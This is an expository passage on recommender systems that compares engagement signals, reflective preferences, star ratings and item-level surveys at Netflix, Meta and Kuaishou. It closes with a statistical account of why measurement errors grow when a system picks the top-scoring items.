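Engagement can also mislead when nobody is acting on impulse. Someone who wants to fix a tap may watch a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. In the model, this case has p at zero, a high q and a low v. With q = 0.95 and v = 1.2, the session is 20 items long and utility is 4, compared with 10 items and a utility of 5 in the first row of the table. According to a theorem in the paper, whenever the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that maximises utility, the engagement-maximising content either has more pull or holds interest for longer with less value per item.

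A theorem also shows that maximising engagement gives users nearly the highest utility available if no content has much pull and all of it has roughly the same value. So the case against engagement depends on what a platform's content is like, and the model includes no estimate of p for any real service. It also assumes that users stay the same from one visit to the next, whereas formal models of addiction include how past consumption changes a person.

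### Films that wait

Testing whether people's plans and choices differ in a consistent direction requires a record of both. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) used records from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post. Each customer kept an ordered list of films, and whenever a disc came back, the company sent the next available film on the list. Customers on the most popular plan could keep three films at home for as long as they liked, with no late fees. The list recorded what they planned to watch, and the order of returns was a good indication of what they watched first.

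The researchers placed films on a scale from "should" (mainly long-term benefits) to "want" (mainly short-term benefits). They collected ratings of 500 films from 145 volunteers, found which features (such as genre and age) predicted the ratings, and used those features to score all 17,258 films in the company's library. The top "should" film was *Kokoda Frontline*, an Oscar-winning documentary from 1942, while *Alien vs. Predator* was near the "want" end.

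The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006. The same customer would be expected to keep *Kokoda Frontline* about 17%, or a day and a half, longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Milkman and colleagues also looked at 11,964 pairs of films rented one after the other. Customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the first film was more of a "should" film than the second, compared with 11.3% when the first was less of a "should" film.

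These results fit what economists call present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. A documentary about the Second World War may look more attractive as a plan for next week than as something to watch tonight after work. But the effect is small. When the researchers analysed customers one at a time, 55% tended to keep "should" films longer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if there were no tendency. The company also recorded when films came back but not whether anyone had watched them, so the results don't establish that these films went unwatched.

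Waiting might even have been sensible, if a demanding film needs a free evening. Milkman and colleagues reply that the gap shrank as customers gained experience, which wouldn't be expected if waiting were best. That is a reasonable argument, but customers might have learned either to watch their documentaries sooner or to stop ordering ones they were never in the mood for. In the second case, their mistake was planning to watch those documentaries, not putting them off.

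### Recommending what people ideally want

If people's behaviour and reflective preferences differ, a recommender system could aim at their reflective preferences. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built one system that aimed at people's ideal preferences and another that aimed at their actual preferences. They first had 898 people look at 52 posts of news articles and rate on a 100-point scale how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They then used these ratings to train two sets of models, which predicted a new person's actual and ideal preferences for ten of the articles from that person's responses to the other 42.

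In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to the 42 posts. Each then received a recommendation for one of the remaining ten articles. They were randomly assigned to be recommended the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, the one the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, or one picked at random. Participants could accept the recommendation or opt for a random article from the ten. They all then had to read the recommended article regardless of their choice, so that the later ratings wouldn't come only from people who had wanted it.

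The two kinds of model often picked the same article for a person, so the main comparison covers only the 2,504 participants for whom the picks differed. All ratings in the table are on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
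| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The actual-preference models were more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, while the ideal-preference models were more likely to recommend personal finance tips. People were keener to click on the actual-preference recommendations and enjoyed them more, but they felt better off after the ideal-preference ones and were willing to pay slightly more for the service that recommended them.

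The experiment was large, and ten of the eleven predictions that Khambatta and colleagues registered in advance came true. But they chose the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them differed widely, so the differences are probably larger than they would be in an ordinary feed. Each participant also read only one article, and the researchers didn't check whether the financial tips helped them.

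Another limitation is that the experiment measured "actual" preferences by asking people a question, not by recording their clicks. It therefore compared two kinds of stated preference, meaning what people report when asked. A system trained on real clicks might have picked different articles. Recommendations fitted to actual preferences, which were what people said they wanted in the moment, also beat random ones on every measure, including whether people felt better off, though they did people less good than recommendations fitted to the other kind of preference.

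### Quick reactions and prejudice

Impulse can also affect which people a user sees. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) starts from psychological research showing that people tend to be more prejudiced in snap decisions than in slow ones. If so, a recommender system trained on quick reactions should learn more prejudice than one trained on considered choices.

In their first laboratory experiment, 981 Americans chose four films from a series of recommendations. Each recommendation came with a randomly assigned first name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a clock that counted in minutes. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. Among unrushed participants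 the difference was 1.4 points, and the evidence for a difference was weaker.

The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed choices. The first placed films recommended by a participant's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, and the second placed them about one place higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to interpret. Participants favoured their own group by 0.5 points when rushed and 0.8 points when not, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. Yet the algorithms trained on the rushed and unrushed choices moved own-group films up by 3.3 and 1.9 places respectively. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages out individual quirks, which can make a faint bias visible, and that ranking films by predicted clicks can magnify small differences. Both effects are real, but an algorithm can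 also pick up a chance pattern in its training data and apply it consistently to everyone. Agan's trial registration, *Automating Automaticity* (2025), describes a larger test with 3,200 white men, half of them in a version where the rushed group gets only one minute. The entry, last updated in July 2025, has no results.

Agan and colleagues also examined two algorithms at Facebook. News Feed orders friends' posts, which people tend to react to quickly, while People You May Know suggests new friends, a choice people say they think about more. In the American study, 662 users shared their screens with an interviewer. Of the first 60 posts in their feed, they rated how much they wanted to see each one that came from a person, and the interviewer noted the poster's apparent race.

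When a user wanted to see two posts equally, News Feed placed the one from a friend of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. Friend suggestions showed no detectable difference by race among the 436 users who went through theirs. A study of 200 users in India, which compared Hindus and Muslims, found a similar gap of 1.11 places in News Feed and no clear gap in friend suggestions, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

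Participants didn't know that the study was about race, and they said they wanted to see posts from other groups about as much as posts from their own. This makes it less likely that the gap just reflects what they wanted. But the two algorithms differ in many ways besides the speed of the choices behind them. The interview questions also differed, since users rated how much they wanted to see each post but how familiar they were with each suggested friend. The American and Indian results are consistent with algorithms learning prejudice from quick reactions, but other explanations are possible.

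If the explanation is right, it matters which signals a ranking formula includes. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural signals over-represent fast emotional reactions, particularly where people produce a lot of them. Using actions that seem deliberate, such as following a news source, may not fully solve the problem. In a five-week experiment with more than 3,000 American Facebook users, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, found that people are largely passive in how they come to follow news sources.

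### Wanting to want something

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires to recommender systems. A first-order desire is a desire for something, such as a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want the cigarette. In one sense of the word, people act authentically when what they do matches the desires they endorse. The convenient division of the user into a fast self and a slow one doesn't quite capture this, because someone may laugh at a silly video at once and be happy to be a person who laughs at silly videos.

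Brown gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire, and she truly wants to paint. Someone who saw only her years of attendance records could conclude that she prefers law. The example also shows that acting against a reflective preference isn't always a failure of impulse control, since she has gone to the office every morning for years.

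Brown imagines someone who scrolls past one video in a feed and watches another for twelve seconds. Those twelve seconds are as ambiguous as a click, and even knowing why the person watched might not be enough to tell what they want. Three viewers could all say the video caught their eye, but one doesn't mind what comes next, another wants the kind of video they skipped, and a third thinks both were a waste of time and wants something else.

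To respond correctly to each user, a recommender system needs information about what that user thinks of having their attention caught. Brown concludes that behaviour-based systems frustrate second-order desires "by design".

That conclusion is somewhat too strong. Brown's cases show that behaviour can differ from second-order desires, but not how often it does. If most people who watch cooking videos are glad that they like cooking videos, a system can satisfy their second-order desires without any information about them. In Khambatta and colleagues' study, too, the actual and ideal picks often coincided.

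### Is the reflective self the true self?

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual preferences, and acknowledge that this is a perspective they have chosen. Agan and colleagues do the same "for convenience" and accept that nobody can know someone's true preferences for certain. This choice has a large effect on the results. In the worked example, each item that the user watches after having had enough counts as worth nothing. If such an item instead brings enjoyment, e, that ought to count, the second part of the session contributes p(e − W)/(1 − p). At p = 0.8, total utility is 1 if e is 0, 3 if e is 0.5, and 5.8 if e is 1.2. In the last case, the user is better off for having stayed, and the platform was right to treat the longer session as a good sign.

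There is some reason to think that e is above zero. Khambatta and colleagues' participants enjoyed articles matched to their actual preferences more than articles matched to their ideals, and they said so after reading, when the temptation was over. Enjoyment is part of what makes a life go well, but people asked about their ideals may leave it out. They may also describe the person they would like to be seen as, for example by saying they would ideally read about pensions every evening.

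People also may not have settled what they want on reflection. Brown cites research suggesting that people construct some preferences when someone asks about them. In Brown's story, the lawyer may have formed her wish to paint only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself in law. If she had answered a survey the week before, she might have sincerely reported that she preferred her career. Reflective preferences also change, as *Compass* (2026), a paper on a tool for steering short-video feeds, points out, so an old survey answer may be no better a guide to what someone wants than a recent click.

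People's behaviour sometimes shows something about them that they have not yet recognised. Brown discusses Ellie House, a BBC journalist who noticed that Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters to her, and came to realise that she was bisexual. If Netflix had offered her only what she would have asked for, she might not have had that prompt. But people can also misread their feeds. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees a lot of conservative religious content and concludes that her own behaviour must be conservative, when the system is showing it to her because of the neighbourhood she lives in. She distances herself from her family to overcome a conservative side that she may not have.

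However, people often act on their reflective preferences. Brown describes an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. No one paid them to use the limits, but 78% set binding ones and kept them through the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. This is hard to explain if people's impulses show what they truly want, since they deliberately made those impulses harder to follow.

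This evidence supports giving reflective preferences considerable weight, especially on how much time to spend, but it doesn't support ignoring enjoyment. Most people who set limits presumably still wanted some screen time, and Khambatta and colleagues acknowledge that aiming at ideals isn't better in every respect.

### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. A company seems to do this when it shows people fewer of the things they click on because it believes they would ideally prefer something else. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, 60% of the people who were recommended an article fitted to their ideals would rather have had a random one. A critic could fairly ask what would give a company the right to keep recommending such articles to them.

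In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) describe a dilemma in helping people who make mistakes, even in important decisions, but also differ in what they want. Leaving people alone respects their differences but does little about the mistakes, while nudging them towards better choices addresses the mistakes but assumes that the same behaviour is good for everyone. Ludwig and colleagues hope AI can resolve this dilemma by acting as a "thought partner" that helps each person work out what they want on reflection.

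Khambatta and colleagues similarly reply that a system that learns each person's own ideals doesn't need anyone to decide what is good for people in general. Their data only partly support this. On the 100-point scale, people's ideal preference for the article the models picked for them averaged 68.3, compared with 65.1 if everyone had received the single article with the highest average ideal rating. Personalisation therefore added 3.2 points for ideals, compared with 6.6 for actual preferences. Either people's ideals are fairly similar or the models were not good at telling them apart. Either way, much of what the system recommended as a person's own ideal was close to what people in general call ideal, which is close to what the critics object to.

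A stronger reply is that a platform can't be neutral by leaving people to their own choices, because a feed has to have some order and those choices train the system that sets it. Ranking by clicks gives impulsive choices more influence over the order, and people who want something else have to work against the system. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but lets livelier music play for longer once it starts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lively session lasts twenty songs and a calm one lasts ten. If the platform maximises listening time, the user has to turn down lively music more than half the time before calm music becomes the better choice for the platform.

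The absence of a neutral ranking doesn't entitle a company to pick whichever one it thinks best. Some remedies interfere less than others, and we can compare them using Kleinberg and colleagues' model. For example, a pause in the feed blocks nothing and gives the forward-looking self a chance to decide whether to continue. Suppose a random tenth of the items are pauses, which have no value or pull and never use up the user's interest. In the worked example with p = 0.8, utility rises from 1 to about 1.3. With p = 0, where nobody is stuck, the pauses only waste time, and utility falls from 5 to about 3.9. Even this mild measure therefore helps some people at the expense of others, unless users can switch it on for themselves.

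## Do ratings and surveys record what behaviour misses?

Companies can ask people what they value when their behaviour doesn't show it, and early recommender systems relied mostly on asking. Variety reported in 2017 that Netflix had relied entirely on star ratings when it began to personalise its suggestions. At one point Netflix held more than 10 billion ratings, and over half of its members had rated more than 50 titles.

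Ratings seem to avoid some of the worst faults of clicks. People usually rate a film after watching it, so they are no longer guessing from the poster, and someone who watched to the end and hated it can say so. But ratings have random and systematic errors of their own, and most of these also affect the short surveys that platforms use today.

### Rating the same film twice

People often disagree with their own earlier ratings. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues had users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, rate films they had rated before. About 60% of the new ratings matched the old ones, according to lecture slides from the University of Michigan. In other trials with films, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between two ratings by the same person ranged from about 0.56 to 0.82 stars.

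This inconsistency limits how accurate any prediction can be. Suppose each rating is a stable opinion plus a random error of typical size s. The difference between two ratings contains two such errors, so its typical size is √2 × s. Dividing 0.56 and 0.82 by √2 gives an s of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 stars. Even a perfect estimate of someone's stable opinion would miss their next rating by about half a star.

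Random errors of this kind average out over many ratings, but the effect of showing users a predicted rating does not. Cosley and colleagues varied the prediction users saw as they rated a film, and the users' ratings moved towards it whether or not it was accurate.

A simple model shows why this matters:

rating = (1 − a) × opinion + a × prediction

A system's prediction can pull the rating a person enters toward it. Let a be the strength of this pull, as a fraction of the gap between the person's opinion and the prediction. Suppose the opinion is 3 stars, the prediction is 4.5 and a is 0.2. The person enters 3.3, so the company measures an error of 1.2 stars when the real error is 1.5. A pull of 20% makes every such error look 20% smaller than it is, and the company then trains the next model on the distorted ratings.

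### The ratings nobody gives

Most people never rate most items, and the missing ratings follow a pattern. Statisticians call data "missing at random" if the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself, given the observed data. Ratings fail this condition if people are more likely to rate items they love than items they feel indifferent about.

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, examined whether people's preferences affect which songs they rate. They studied 5,400 listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, who had each already rated at least ten songs. Of these listeners, 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, 78% said the same of songs they hated, and 37% of songs they felt neutral about. About 65% said that their preferences affected whether they rated a song.

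Each listener then rated ten songs that the researchers had picked at random. Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer in this survey than among the ratings the same people had chosen to give. In about 1,700 cases across the wider study, a listener had rated the same song both in the survey and in ordinary use, and the two ratings agreed well. The gap therefore came mainly from which songs people rated, not from harsher scoring in the survey.

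The listeners' answers suggest that willingness to rate explains only part of the gap. If people rated songs they loved or hated and skipped the rest, that would explain why there are too few threes, but not why there are so many fives. The many fives probably come from what people heard, since listeners could steer their stations towards songs they liked.

A model fitted to such ratings tends to overestimate how much people would like the songs they never hear. Engineers usually test a model by hiding some of the ratings and checking whether it can predict them, but this doesn't reveal the error because the hidden ratings come from the same favourable sample. Marlin and colleagues got better predictions for the random songs by estimating how likely listeners were to rate a song at all, depending on the score they would give it.

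### Why Netflix gave up stars

Netflix replaced its stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down in April 2017. In *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, Netflix's product director Cameron Johnson explained that many members were confused about what the stars did. Shopping sites publish an average of their star ratings, so people rate to help other shoppers, but Netflix used a member's stars to adjust that member's own suggestions. Thumbs made this purpose clearer, and members gave three times as many ratings in tests.

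A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating can carry less information than a star rating. If people use every option equally often, a five-star scale carries log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, per rating, and a two-option scale carries 1 bit. Three thumbs ratings in place of one star rating could carry up to 3 bits, so Netflix may have gained information overall. These are upper limits, though, and the extra ratings cover more films without restoring the lost detail about how much a person liked each one. In the MovieLens experiments, scales with more stars gave slightly better predictions, and a like-or-dislike scale shifted answers towards "like".

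Netflix's second reason for dropping star ratings was a big mismatch between what members rated highly and what they watched. According to Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017), Todd Yellin, then Netflix's vice president of product, said members gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watched the silly films more often. He concluded that behaviour was the more important signal.

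What people watch may predict tonight's viewing better than their ratings do, but it isn't necessarily a better guide to what they value. A person can sincerely think a documentary is excellent and want only one a month. Milkman and colleagues found a similar gap in DVD rentals between what people planned to watch and what they watched. But a high rating may partly reflect the film's subject. A viewer may feel that a documentary about a war deserves five stars, even if watching it did little for them.

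Netflix treats a thumbs-up as a request for similar titles and a thumbs-down as a reason to stop suggesting the title, so each rating both expresses an opinion and affects recommendations. Neither rating lets viewers say that they admired a harrowing film but don't want more like it.

### Several judgements in one number

A film can be well made, fun and informative to different degrees, and a single rating has to combine these qualities. In an invented example, Ana and Ben agree about two films on all three criteria. Ana weights the criteria equally, while Ben gives half the weight to fun and a quarter to each of the others.

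| Film | Well made | Fun | Informative | Ana's overall rating | Ben's overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Comedy | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4.25 |

Ana's ratings are identical, so a system relying on them could offer her the documentary on an evening when she wants to laugh. Ben's documentary rating is half a star below Ana's, and a system that compared the two would treat this as a difference of opinion about the film, when they differ only in what they care about. Averaging more ratings wouldn't separate the criteria, because people combine them before entering a number.

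A survey can ask about one criterion at a time. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, the American music awards. The person may like the Grammys, the artist or the dress, and a survey could ask which. In *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, Gupta (2021) describes how Facebook began asking people in 2019 whether a post was worth their time, then tested narrower questions about whether posts were inspiring and which topics people wanted more or less of.

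### How an answer reaches the feed

In an item-level survey, the platform randomly picks a small share of views and asks the user a question about the item. This removes much of the problem that Marlin and colleagues found, since users no longer choose which items to judge, though they still choose whether to answer.

The company then corrects for people who don't answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it sends 10,000 questions to frequent users and 10,000 to occasional users. Frequent users answer 4% of the time and 80% of their answers are positive, while occasional users answer 1% of the time and 50% of theirs are positive. The company receives 500 answers, of which 370, or 74%, are positive. The right figure for the two groups together is 65%. To recover it, the company divides each answer by the chance of getting one, so an answer from a frequent user counts 25 times and one from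 an occasional user counts 100 times:

(320 × 25 + 50 × 100) / (400 × 25 + 100 × 100) = 13,000 / 20,000 = 65%

The correction works only if, within each group, the people who answer resemble those who don't, which is a weaker form of the earlier missing-at-random assumption. If annoyed users close the survey and contented ones fill it in, measured satisfaction will be too high, and weighting by how often people use the app won't fix it.

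Next, engineers train a model to predict how any user would answer the survey about any item. Its inputs can include the content, the user's history and the platform's existing predictions of likes and watch time. Engineers then add the predicted answer to the ranking formula. In the earlier example, the puppy photo scored 0.245 and the parking argument 0.28. Suppose the chance of a positive survey answer is 60% for the puppy and 35% for the argument. If that chance has a weight of 0.2, the scores become 0.365 and 0.35, and the puppy ranks first. With a weight of 0.1, they become 0.305 and 0.315, and the argument still ranks first.

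For the vast majority of views, the ranking uses a prediction of how the person would have answered a survey. Other people's real answers improve this prediction because the model can learn from them what a pattern of behaviour usually means. If people who watch a certain kind of video for a long time tend to say it was "not worth my time", for example, the model can learn that link. But two users with identical records will get identical predictions, even if they would have answered differently.

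Predicted survey answers can still change a feed noticeably. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. *USM* (2024) uses survey modelling, with a correction for bias, to limit users' negative experiences.

### Meta's interest survey

In a 2026 account of Reels, Facebook's short-video feed, Meta describes asking a random share of viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from one to five. Meta weights the answers to correct for sampling and non-response, then uses them to train a small model whose inputs are the main ranking model's predictions. Much of what this model learns is therefore how far a predicted like or a long predicted watch time indicates interest.

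Meta found that the model was more accurate than the rule of thumb the company had used before, with overall accuracy rising from 59.5% to 71.5%. Precision, the share of videos marked as a match that viewers also considered a match, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of all matches that the method found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%.

Meta doesn't state what share of answers were positive, but only a share of about 39% is consistent with the old rule's precision, recall and accuracy. The new model's figures give the same share. For every 1,000 videos, the results were therefore roughly as follows.

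| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos marked as a match | 369 | 411 |
| Marked, and the viewer agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Marked, but the viewer disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |

Marking no videos at all would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. Marking videos at random would have given a precision of 39%, so the old rule's 48.3% was a small improvement on chance and the new model's 63.2% is a substantial one. More than a third of the new model's marks are still wrong, judging by the viewers' own answers.

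Meta reduced the five possible answers to two before training. This makes modelling easier and reduces noise, but it also erases differences of degree. Wherever the dividing line falls, some neighbouring answers become opposites and others become identical, so a viewer's mild interest and lifelong passion may get the same label.

In a test on more than 10 million users, Meta modestly boosted videos with a high predicted interest and moved down those with a low one. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention, without giving a figure, and more niche videos in place of generally popular ones. If the 5.4% is a relative change from about 39%, roughly two more videos in every hundred matched the viewer's interests, which is a real improvement at Meta's scale. Because engagement rose as well, Meta did not have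 to choose between what people said and what they did in this test.

### Asking whether people will come back

In *Retentive Relevance*, Meta researchers Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked viewers how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They compared this question with "Was this video worth your time?" and with the interest question, worded as in the Reels survey. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers across 18 countries. The survey appeared after randomly selected videos, including ones people had skipped.

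They then predicted whether each person would return the next day, first using 28 days of history and other data, and then adding one survey answer.

| Data used | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| With "likely to return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| With "match your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

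Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference, removing nearly a quarter of the errors. That effect is surprisingly large for one answer about one video, since a person may watch hundreds in a day and the quality of a single one should hardly affect whether they return the next day. The answer probably also reflects how attached the person is to the service, because someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully say they are likely to return after almost any video.

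Attachment alone can't help with ranking, since it would raise every video in a person's feed equally and leave the order unchanged. Bakhshi and colleagues therefore needed a live test. They trained a model to predict the answers, counting "likely" and "very likely" as positive and the two "unlikely" options as negative. They dropped the neutral answers, which had made the model worse at telling the groups apart. With p as the predicted chance of a positive answer, the ranking changed as follows:

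- if p is above 0.76, the video's score rises by a fixed amount;
- if p is below 0.38, the score falls, by more the lower p is;
- anywhere in between, the score stays the same.

Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. The like rate rose by 0.169% and the skip rate fell by 0.188%. Complaints changed more, with 1.4% less reported content and 2.6% fewer "not interested" clicks. So the predictions did contain some information about particular videos, but the model's inputs included signs of negative feedback, which may account for part of the fall in complaints.

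People were about as likely to return the next day whether or not they had rated a video "worth your time". A company that cares about retention could conclude that the question isn't useful, while someone who cares about value could conclude that next-day visits are a poor measure of it. The interest question is a reason for caution about both conclusions. It didn't help predict next-day visits, yet Meta reports that ranking Reels with it improved retention. A single answer may be a weak predictor of whether a person will return, even though a feed full of better-matched videos brings more people back.

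### Satisfaction at Kuaishou

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at the short-video company Kuaishou that asked viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" They could tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" without leaving the video. The question appeared on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those led to a tap, so the company got an answer for less than one view in 10,000.

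With so few answers, ordinary training would drown them in data on behaviour. Li and colleagues gave the answers their own small set of parameters. The main part of the model learns from behaviour and the small part learns from answers, and the software stops each from overwriting the other. To transfer what the small part has learned, they adapted direct preference optimisation, a method that developers use to train language models on pairs of better and worse responses. Here each pair consists of a video with a better answer and a video with a worse one. Training minimises the sum

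total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ × answer loss + λ₂ × transfer loss

where a loss measures how badly the model fits one kind of data. The two λ values set how much the answers count, so a judgement about their importance enters here and not in the ranking formula.

Li and colleagues wanted answers from people who had seen enough of a video to judge it, so the survey question appeared only after someone had watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. As a result, a video so bad that everyone leaves after three seconds collects no "dissatisfied" answers, and the company has to rely on behaviour to detect it.

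They checked that the answers were meaningful by comparing them with behaviour, and found that satisfied viewers were more active than usual on the video and dissatisfied viewers less active. Bakhshi and colleagues made nearly the opposite argument for their own question, stressing that its answers shared little information with likes and other engagement. Some overlap with behaviour is reassuring, because answers unrelated to it might be noise, but answers that matched it perfectly would add nothing. Neither check shows whether to trust the behaviour or the answer when people watch a video to the end and call it unsatisfying.

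### What each company counted as success

All three projects reported gains, but they measured different things.

| | Meta | Bakhshi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the question is about | A match with the viewer's interests | An intention to return | Satisfaction with this video |
| Survey answers in the live test | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | None reported | Satisfied +0.5% to +0.9%, dissatisfied −0.7% to −1.1% |
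| Engagement | Total engagement +5.2% | Like rate +0.17% | Watch time +0.5% to +0.6% |
| Retention | Improved, no figure | Sessions per user +0.03% | Seven-day measure +0.04% |

In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that surveys about single items help retention, although several platforms had privately told them that such surveys do. The newer results provide some public evidence, but the effects are very small and the periods covered are short. The test at Kuaishou lasted seven days, and Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't establish anything about users' long-run value.

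The choice of question also depends on the company's existing goals. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had tried different wordings until they found one that correlated with their own quality measures. According to former employees, Facebook chose the question "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. This is a sensible way to find a useful question, but it favours surveys that agree with what the company already measures. A company would be less likely to add a question to its formula if the answers revealed widespread regret among its most loyal users.

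### Wording, timing and weak predictions

Small changes in wording can produce different answers. Participants in the workshop had often found significant differences between asking whether a post made someone angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They had also found it hard to get ratings other than four or five on a five-point scale, because most videos meet a standard as low as "worth your time". One YouTube survey got around this by offering five options, four of them positive: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

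A stated preference isn't necessarily a reflective one, and timing affects how much thought goes into it. Bakhshi and colleagues asked people straight after the video, while the experience and emotion were fresh, and Li and colleagues let them answer with a single tap during playback. Asking this early reduces memory errors, but a tap in the middle of a scrolling session may be as impulsive as a like. Gupta describes Facebook's surveys as mostly separate from the immediate reaction to a post, which gives people more time to think but makes memory errors more likely.

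When people take time to answer, they may favour what they think is worthwhile over what they enjoy, as they may when they give a documentary five stars. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, the articles that left people feeling better off weren't the ones they enjoyed most, so a survey that asks only about worth or only about enjoyment will tend to miss the other.

One platform told the workshop that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with the actual answers, though it could do better in some cases. A correlation of 0.2 means that the predictions account for only 0.2², or 4%, of the variation in the answers. Some of the remaining variation is noise that no model could predict, because people often contradict their own ratings.

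Weak predictions can still help a system choose from a large pool. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.2, the 10% of items with the highest predictions average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean prediction. Their actual answers would then average 0.2 × 1.75, or 0.35, standard deviations above the mean answer. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one, that is about a third of a point. The gain is useful across a whole feed but far too small to support a claim about what one person thinks of one video.

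The figure of 0.2 may also be out of date. Meta's results for Reels imply a correlation of about 0.14 between the old rule's yes-or-no predictions and viewers' answers, and about 0.41 for the new model. The comparison is rough, because the two companies may have asked different questions and measured accuracy differently, but it suggests that more answers and better models can reduce this weakness considerably.

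Better models can't supply information that the surveys didn't collect. Someone may be fully satisfied with a video about a plane crash, find that it matches their interests and expect to come back for more, but still not want another one the night before a flight. None of the three surveys lets them report that, though they could do so in an instruction in their own words.

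## Why do a signal's errors grow once a system optimises it?

Clicks, ratings and survey answers all measure value with some error. Errors that averaged out to zero would do little harm if a system only measured items, but a recommender system uses its measurements to choose the items with the highest scores. An item can score highly because it has a lot of value or because it has a large error in its favour, so the chosen items tend to have both more value and larger favourable errors than the average item.

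### Picking the top score

Suppose that each item's score is

score = value + error

where value and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of zero and a variance of one. The error is everything that separates the score from the value. It includes wrong predictions of what a user will click on, and also right predictions of clicks the user will regret.

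The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages 3.24, so the top score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average about 2.3 of that top score is value and 2.3 is error. The most valuable of the 1,000 items has a value of about 3.2 on average, but it usually isn't the one with the highest score.

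| Candidates | Top score | Value of the top-scoring item | Error of the top-scoring item | Value of the best item in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The chosen item's error grows as the pool grows, even though no single item's error changes. A defender of engagement signals could accept all of this, because the chosen item's value rises too. Choosing by score is still much better than choosing at random, but not as good as the scores make it look.

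An engineer who knew the variances could correct for this. The best estimate of an item's value is its score multiplied by

variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

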